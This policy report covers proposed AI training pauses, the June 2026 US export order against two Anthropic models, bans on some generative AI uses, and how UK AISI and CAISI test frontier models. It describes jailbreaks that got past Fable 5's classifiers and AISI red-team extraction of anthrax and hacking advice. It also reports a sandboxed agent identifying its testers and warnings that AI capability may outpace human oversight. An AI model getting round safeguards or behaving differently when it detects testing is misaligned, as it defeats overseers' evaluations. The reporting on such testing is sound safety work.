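A very simple model gives a rough estimate of how much a pause would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, but there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of them. The expected benefit is 75% of 50, or 37.5 years' worth. A one-year pause leaves 49 years of benefits, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk to about 23.5%, which is a modest reduction.

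Somebody with a serious illness may care mostly about the next 10 years. Over that period, the risk would have to fall to about 17% for the same pause to break even, which is a lot to expect from one year. The model leaves out many things, including that a catastrophe could be much worse than losing the benefits of AI. But it helps explain why reasonable people disagree, and why nobody should assume that delay is harmless.

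A pause on training would also leave doctors and researchers with the models they already have, and hospitals are still working out how to use those. Smaller models built for a single scientific task could stay below the cap.

Cyber defence is a harder case because criminals and hostile governments would not pause. Defenders can still do a lot with existing models. During OpenAI's September pause, agents attacking the company's own defences found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in widely used web software. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. A good pause would exempt work like this. But if a pause lasted years, any country outside the agreement would keep improving its models while the defenders' models stayed the same.

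### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier laboratories favour companies that can afford large legal teams. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the incumbents would write the rules and shut out new competitors. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to switch AI off.

The effect depends on the kind of pause. A compute cap by itself mostly hurts the leaders, because they have to stop while smaller companies can keep growing until they reach the cap. His criticism applies better to the licensing system that often follows a pause. If a company needs expensive audits and official approval before it can train a large model, companies that already have both will have an advantage. Governments could reduce that advantage by paying for smaller developers' tests and by keeping the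 leading companies' staff off the body that grants approval.

His worry about officials is harder to answer, because a government that can stop any training run could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Time limits, written reasons and a right to go to court would help. The FRONTIER Act includes these safeguards in its power to suspend a model.

### Britain alone, America alone, or both with China

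A pause by Britain alone would stop work only at laboratories in Britain, chiefly Google DeepMind's in London. DeepMind's American parent could probably move much of that work to California, and OpenAI and Anthropic would keep training models in America. Britain can't count on seeing their new models early, either. Business Standard reported that in September the Trump administration asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British pause might set an example to other countries but would do very little to reduce the risk.

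An American pause would stop most of the leading developers at once. Even a pause of a few months could be worthwhile if the companies knew what they wanted to fix. It would become harder to sustain as Chinese models caught up. Trump has shown no interest in a pause.

Only an agreement that includes China could plausibly last for years, and the US and China have barely started talking about AI. On 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held their first AI dialogue. Two days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

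Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. The US has no federal reporting requirement of this kind, so the channel currently depends on what American companies choose to tell their government. Triolo thinks an AI agent getting into computers without permission is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

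On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful groundwork for a pause, because countries need to agree on how to test models before they can agree on which ones to stop.

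Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

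That is a real change for a president who had dismissed international guardrails two months earlier, but neither government has announced a limit on training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the US in AI to believe it can catch up. The two leaders should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

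## Which generative AI systems and uses have been banned or held back?

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. Other restrictions are narrower. Criminal law bans some uses of generative AI, such as making sexual images of real people. Schools and government offices have banned chatbots on their own devices, and American voters have blocked some of the data centres that AI runs on.

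### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for finding and fixing software weaknesses. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that there were around 50 partners.

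Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. That covered customers in the UK, British people living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

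The department acted after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on Amazon researchers' finding that a prompt could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic said this was routine defensive work. When it tested weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could write the same code. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, as saying the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Anthropic had shown her the report and had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government did not publish its case. Three days after the order,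 Hoefer wrote in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that almost everything known about it was second-hand. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the list included more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 stayed blocked. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

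This is the same event as the 18-day suspension of Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* counts the 18 days from the order to its withdrawal, not from the launch. Business Standard later wrote that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. That also describes the June order, although the public had already been using Fable 5 for three days. The order was strictly speaking a short ban rather than a pause, because no published account mentions an end date or a condition for lifting it.

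### Was the order lawful?

This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
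- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, under which the department can tell a company that it needs a licence. The department must see an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The first difficulty is that it is unclear whether anyone had exported anything. A customer in Manchester who uses Fable 5 sends a question to a data centre and gets an answer back, but the model's parameters never leave the company's control. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it now lacks that power.

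The order also covered far more people than its second legal ground, the rule on military intelligence, seems to allow. That rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign national, whatever they wanted the model for. The government's best argument is that foreign intelligence services would want a model this good at hacking, and Mayer Brown accepts that this fear had a factual basis.

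Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Because the department lifted the controls, the courts may never rule on whether the order was lawful. The department could use the same powers again.

Such controls may also become less effective over time. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares them with American attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed because the software was soon available worldwide. A frontier model is easier to control while its developer runs it as a service and can switch it off. But Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese company that Lutnick's letter could not apply to.

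### What it meant for Britain

The disruption in Britain was probably small, because users had only three days to come to rely on the model. The Leeds solicitor could have gone back to Claude Opus 4.8 for her contracts. The cutoff was more worrying for ministers, because a foreign government had imposed it on British users without warning.

According to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026), Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying for a British exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. Starmer's spokesman denied making such a request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. Both accounts could be true if the lobbying was informal.

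In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether relying on American companies had become a national security weakness. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that Britain should build technologies "that no one else can do without". By August, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. In September, Anthropic at first gave its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted American organisations.

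The US government also limited UK AISI's early access to new models for a few weeks that autumn. When it relented, Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last. According to NDTV Profit, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The terms of the models' return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, including some trying to make their own software safer. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, tested the new safeguards.

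The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. Fortune (2026) reported that the company is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. That could help prevent another such dispute, because the government and the company had no agreed standard for deciding whether the Amazon finding mattered.

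These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them after the government had shown that it could take two products off the market in an afternoon. Lutnick said his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Yet no statute requires anyone to approve a new model, and the executive order Trump signed on 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

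A government hostile to AI regulation has held back a frontier model, citing national security. It is much less clear that the danger justified the order. A grudge against Anthropic may have played a part, since the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on 26 June another developer said it was giving its new models to only a small group of partners at first, at the government's request.

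### Sexual images

Criminal law restricts what people do with a model, so the model can usually stay on sale. In January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. Ofcom opened an investigation and xAI restricted the feature, but Grok stayed available in Britain.

| | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
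| Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | A crime since February 2026 | No general offence |
| Sharing one without consent | A crime since January 2024 | A crime since May 2025 |
| Getting it taken down | Ofcom can fine platforms that fail in their duties on illegal content | Platforms have had to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request since May 2026 |
| Realistic AI images of child sexual abuse | A crime to make, share or possess | A crime to make or share; courts may protect private possession if no real child is shown |

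In England, it is an offence to use an app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague, even if the person who makes it never shows it to anyone. In the US, making the picture breaks no general federal law until the person publishes it or threatens to, though state law may apply sooner. Posting it online can lead to up to two years in prison under the Take It Down Act. Trump signed the act in May 2025 after it passed Congress almost unanimously, so he evidently doesn't object to AI rules that address this kind of harm.

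Much of the difference comes from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children, partly because nobody had abused a real child to make them. Congress then passed narrower laws, which rely partly on the rules against obscenity. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of making thousands of such images with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the Constitution protects the possession of obscene material at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

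Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered "pseudo-photographs" since 1994, so making a realistic indecent AI image of a child is illegal even if the child does not exist. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison.

British ministers' Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, also created an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images. This is closer to banning a system, but it would not cover a general-purpose model that somebody misuses. Developers who tested whether their model could produce such images risked committing a crime if it did, so ministers proposed a defence for authorised testers.

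### Schools and government devices

In January 2023 New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks because it was worried about cheating and wrong answers. Pupils with a phone or a computer at home could still use ChatGPT, so the ban probably mainly excluded those who had neither. The schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban four months later. England has had no national ban. The Department for Education lets schools decide, but exam boards count it as malpractice if pupils pass off AI work as their own.

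The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 because it might leak House data to outside cloud services. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that staff would get a version with better data protection. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions similarly barred its staff from using ChatGPT, then ran a trial of Copilot. In both cases, a more secure product addressed most of the concerns.

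Bans on DeepSeek are harder to reverse. Texas banned the Chinese company's app from state government devices in January 2025, and New York followed in February. Officials feared that the Chinese government could get users' data, which the company can't fix with a software update.

An institution can also ban a product to pressure its maker. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March. None of these bans stopped the public from using the products.

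### Data centres

American voters passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. Landes cites a figure of about 33, and the higher figure may be closer to the number of measures on the ballot than to the number that passed. On either count, most of the measures passed.

Local governments have this power because they control land use, but that doesn't let them decide what a company trains. A developer that loses a vote in one county can also try another. The measures therefore raise costs and cause delays, but they can't by themselves limit how capable AI becomes.

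Texas's pause on grid approvals can hold up a data centre as effectively as a ban on building it, because a data centre can't run without power. The state had already tightened its rules in 2025 with a law requiring users that need 75 megawatts or more to pay for studies of their effect on the grid and accept power cuts in an emergency. A company can partly avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis.

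A nationwide halt to data centre construction would need an Act of Congress. Sanders's moratorium bill would impose one, but most other federal proposals would let companies keep building on certain terms. Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permitting and protect other customers from higher electricity bills.

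These restrictions are also an imprecise way to make AI safer. Data centres that run hospital software and those that train frontier models both need land and power, and a local vote usually applies to both in the same way.

### Has Britain "effectively banned superintelligence"?

Narayan's claim at the Labour conference rests on Britain's shortage of energy and data centres and on its copyright law.

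The argument about capacity is partly right. Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced chips. At the rate used earlier for the training compute threshold, it would need nearly a year and a half of doing nothing else to perform 10^26 operations. But the shortage may not last. In September 2025, Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced plans for a site in Essex with about 23,000 newer and faster chips, and no law on superintelligence would stop anyone from using them to train a frontier model.

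Training a generative AI model involves copying huge numbers of books, articles and pictures. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission only if they are doing non-commercial research. A company that copied such works in Britain to train a commercial model would therefore need licences.

John Buyers, the lawyer who thought Narayan had overstated the law, told Breese that the minister was really describing how difficult and expensive it would be to get those licences. If a developer trains without them and the owners sue, a court can award damages and order the developer to stop using their works.

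A very rich company may decide to pay to settle a legal claim. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in the US whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and it kept developing models.

Infringement is mainly a civil matter, but the 1988 act makes it a crime to deal commercially in copies that a person knows, or has reason to believe, are infringing. That offence would cover the sale of an AI model only if the model itself counted as an infringing copy. The High Court considered almost the same question in a civil case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

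Getty said that Stability AI had used millions of its photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion. Getty later dropped its copyright claims about the training and about the pictures the model produced. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was itself an infringing copy of the photographs, so importing it into the UK broke the law.

The court rejected this in November 2025. It accepted that something intangible, such as software, can be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's parameters do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won a small part of its separate trade mark claim because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

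The court did not decide whether training a model in Britain on unlicensed photographs would infringe copyright, because Getty had abandoned that claim. It also did not decide when a model-generated picture is an unlawful copy. The case therefore does not settle whether Narayan's view of training in Britain is correct.

But it weakens his claim about superintelligence. Under the High Court's reasoning, if a company trained a model in Virginia on unlicensed British books and sold access to it in Birmingham, the model would not be an infringing copy as long as its parameters did not store the books.

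## What can the two governments' AI institutes do?

Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can stop a company from selling access to a dangerous model. They can test a frontier model before its public release, but only if the developer agrees. They can then tell the developer what they find and warn their own governments.

### From Bletchley Park to two institutes

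UK AISI began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

Sunak's government then set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team of specialists chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. On 1 and 2 November 2023 he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The US, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

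On the summit's last day, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

The US announced its own institute at the same summit. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards and has almost no regulatory role. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models before release.

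That April, the two governments had signed a memorandum in which they promised common testing methods, at least one joint test of a publicly available model, and staff exchanges between their institutes. The memorandum wasn't a treaty, and it gave neither institute a right to see any company's models.

UK AISI had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, when it announced an office in San Francisco to be near the companies and the engineers it hoped to hire, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It also published its first results, on five models that were already public. Basic jailbreaks worked on all five, and none could manage long, complex tasks without a person supervising.

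### What changed in 2025

Britain renamed its AI institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also removed mentions of "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its website, according to a Politico comparison cited in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Hogarth, still its chair, said the institute would continue to take seriously the risk of losing control of very advanced systems.

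Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, wrote that the new name was mostly an attempt to please Trump. It also called the narrower remit sensible, because arguments about bias had made it harder to get Republicans to agree on catastrophic risks. Both views seem right, since the institute dropped work that Washington disliked and kept its work on extreme risks.

That month Peter Kyle told The Times he was confident Trump would not oppose Labour's planned law requiring testing before release. Nineteen months later, Trump's officials tried to restrict even the institute's voluntary access.

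The American institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its purpose changed more than UK AISI's did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI kept the job of testing American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It was also meant to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, help American companies compete, and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered excessive. CAISI may find it awkward to publish bad news about the industry it is supposed to help.

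In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with Trump's order on terminology. NIST still describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing.

| | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce |
| Legal basis | A ministerial decision, with no statute of its own | A decision by the commerce secretary, with no statute of its own |
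| Power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None, but its parent department controls exports |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million (roughly $88 million) | About $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Fewer; $10 million would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads |
| Present tasks | Testing models for misuse in hacking, science and crime; research on loss of control; draft standards for the G20; planning for incidents involving AI agents | Testing American and foreign models for security risks; voluntary standards; guidance on incidents during training and testing |

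The British budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece that also mentions £240 million of government money in 2025. That would cover nearly four years at the present rate of spending, so it was probably meant to last several years. The extra £120 million in the autumn 2026 Budget would pay for almost two more years.

### How pre-release testing works

Before testing starts, the developer and the institute agree on what the testers will see, what they must keep secret and how they may use the results. Either side can withdraw. A columnist in Mint says that UK AISI's staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements and that many of them privately want more government intervention.

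The developer then gives the testers access. It normally keeps the model's parameters on its own computers and opens a private connection, much like the one a paying customer uses. It may also provide a version with some safeguards switched off. Testers need both versions to answer different questions. If the public version refuses to help with a nerve agent, for example, they need the less guarded version to find out whether the model has no useful information or has a great deal that the safeguards block.

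Testers can put specialist questions to the model and have experts mark the answers. They can also give it tools and a long task to do alone, or try to get past its safeguards. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which carries another part of the New York Times report, describes how UK AISI's red team got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax after it had refused. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest model at the time. This time is useful to know because a safeguard that takes specialists six hours to get past will stop most amateurs. UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

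A good test result is harder to interpret than a bad one, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had run an AI agent in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

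The results go to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. UK AISI also briefs ministers and the security services. The public usually gets less information. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 models but combined the results to show general trends. A buyer such as a hospital therefore could not use it to check how a particular model performed.

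Suppose that a week before a model's launch, UK AISI gets past its safeguards on biological weapons in two hours. The developer improves the safeguards, and the testers then need ten hours to get past them. No law sets a minimum time, so the developer can postpone the launch, limit it to trusted customers or go ahead as planned.

British ministers could call a company's chief executive or warn the public. The American government has a stronger option in export controls, which can cut a company off from foreign customers. The Commerce Department used them against two Anthropic models in June 2026. CAISI has no more legal power than UK AISI, but it is part of that department, so companies have good reason to take its findings seriously.

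### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's best-known evaluation tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. One was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide a piece of text inside a deliberately vulnerable computer system and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. UK AISI sorts these challenges by difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

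Each of those challenges tests a fairly narrow skill, whereas a real attack requires many skills in sequence. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second simulation, based on an industrial control system.

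Ten attempts is a small sample, so with 3 successes the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. If the rate is 30% and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

The simulation was also easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The result is therefore more worrying for a small firm with no security staff than for a large bank.

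Anthropic had already restricted Mythos, so the government warned the people who might be attacked. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI could now do work that used to need rare expertise. The law firm Wiggin quotes their statement that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The government went from evaluation to public warning in just over a week, and no statute would have made that much faster.

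### CAISI's evaluations

The nearest American equivalent is a December 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model, which CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, ran jointly with UK AISI. The American half of the cyber test used 40 publicly available capture-the-flag challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. The 45% isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 73%, because the challenges were different and probably much easier. The o1 test also included nothing like the 32-step network.

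CAISI's best-known work since then is on Chinese models. In September 2025, it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST also lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that CAISI estimated was about eight months behind the frontier.

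CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because they are open-weight. For the same reason, criminals could already have had copies by the time CAISI reported that DeepSeek's model was easy to misuse.

CAISI has also tested many American models under its agreements. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but it has published very few, perhaps for good security reasons. Even so, outsiders know far more about the poor results of a Chinese company's models than about any poor results of American ones.

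Since its latest change of name, the centre has published voluntary guidance for developers on how to prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation. Following it could help to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The access dispute of 2026

In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in Parliament on 9 September. Burnham spoke in general terms about AI's risks to national security, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

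The model was Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that it was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad. Bloomberg later reported that Anthropic had given UK AISI no explanation.

Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September and promoted UK AISI as a leader in international AI safety during the trip. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the day of the meeting (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

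Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and also gave the reason "because they're American companies". The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

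That last claim is hard to reconcile with the record. UK AISI had published results on Mythos Preview within six days of its announcement, and only weeks earlier it had tested Astra before its release. American officials may have reviewed both models first. If so, the request only enforced an existing order of priority; if not, it was a new policy.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Narayan. Neither company nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

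Narayan confirmed the outcome the next day in a speech at Imperial College London, saying Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent meeting between King Charles and technology executives with helping the conversations, NDTV Profit reported. He also said testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

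Some parts of this story are much better established than others. A minister has said publicly that UK AISI has access to new models and is testing them, and its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1. Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed officials, although one was American and another was British, and they spoke to different news organisations. Only Politico's sources named the office that made the request and gave a reason for it.

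Nobody has shown that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, and Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government is consistent with that. But Anthropic did not give the request as its reason, and it might have restricted the model anyway. Narayan's example does not establish whether UK AISI has since tested Mythos 5.1, because it concerns Gemini, a Google model, and the reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic.

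### The letter of 29 November

Seven weeks after access resumed, UK AISI sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham its starkest warning so far, in a letter signed by its directors. Burnham had the letter published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*) and read its main conclusion to MPs. The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times, they also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

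Its argument starts from how much research AI already does. Inc. Russia reports figures that the companies shared with the institute. At Anthropic, AI was substantially involved in more than 90% of research work. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the researchers were paid, not counting shares.

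The letter warns that even partial automation could be dangerous. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the rest. For example, if a person can carefully review 20 experiments a week and the agents run 200, the company has to rely on a model's judgement for the other 180. A mistake in those reviews could affect how the company trains its next model, which may then review later experiments. UK AISI thinks progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027.

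The evidence on hacking supports the same conclusion. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that UK AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had revised this to under five months. The revision raises the yearly growth in task length from just under threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models since February have improved even faster.

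The directors acknowledged several reasons they could be wrong. Developers might run short of computing power or training data. Models are still poor at interpreting ambiguous results, which is a large part of research. Many of the figures are the companies' own estimates, and hours of agent work are a weak measure of progress if much of the work is no good. In its accompanying primer, UK AISI accepts that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

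The letter can still be a good basis for policy despite that uncertainty, just as a minister can decide to build flood defences without knowing the year of the flood. But the uncertainty makes the quality of the evidence very important, and UK AISI got much of its evidence because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to provide it. It plans to publish draft standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and risk management, and these will also be voluntary.

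### Is voluntary access enough?

Under the voluntary system, UK AISI tested more than 30 models within about two years without any legal power to see them, and developers fixed flaws it found. A company can show UK AISI a model without its safeguards and not worry that a bad result will lead to a fine. The company also gets free testing by people who have seen its competitors' models. If testing were compulsory, lawyers might argue for weeks about what the company had to hand over, and the institute might get only the legal minimum.

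Mint's columnist also argues that UK AISI is a more credible judge than an evaluator hired by the developer, like the outside auditors in the White House accord, because it has no commercial interest in the results and is far from Silicon Valley.

But when testing is voluntary, an institute sees only what the developer chooses to show it. Suppose a company has two new models, offers UK AISI the one it plans to sell and keeps the stronger one for its own research. The institute could report accurately on the model it tested, and ministers would still know nothing about the more dangerous one. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote that companies' voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to make independent audits compulsory.

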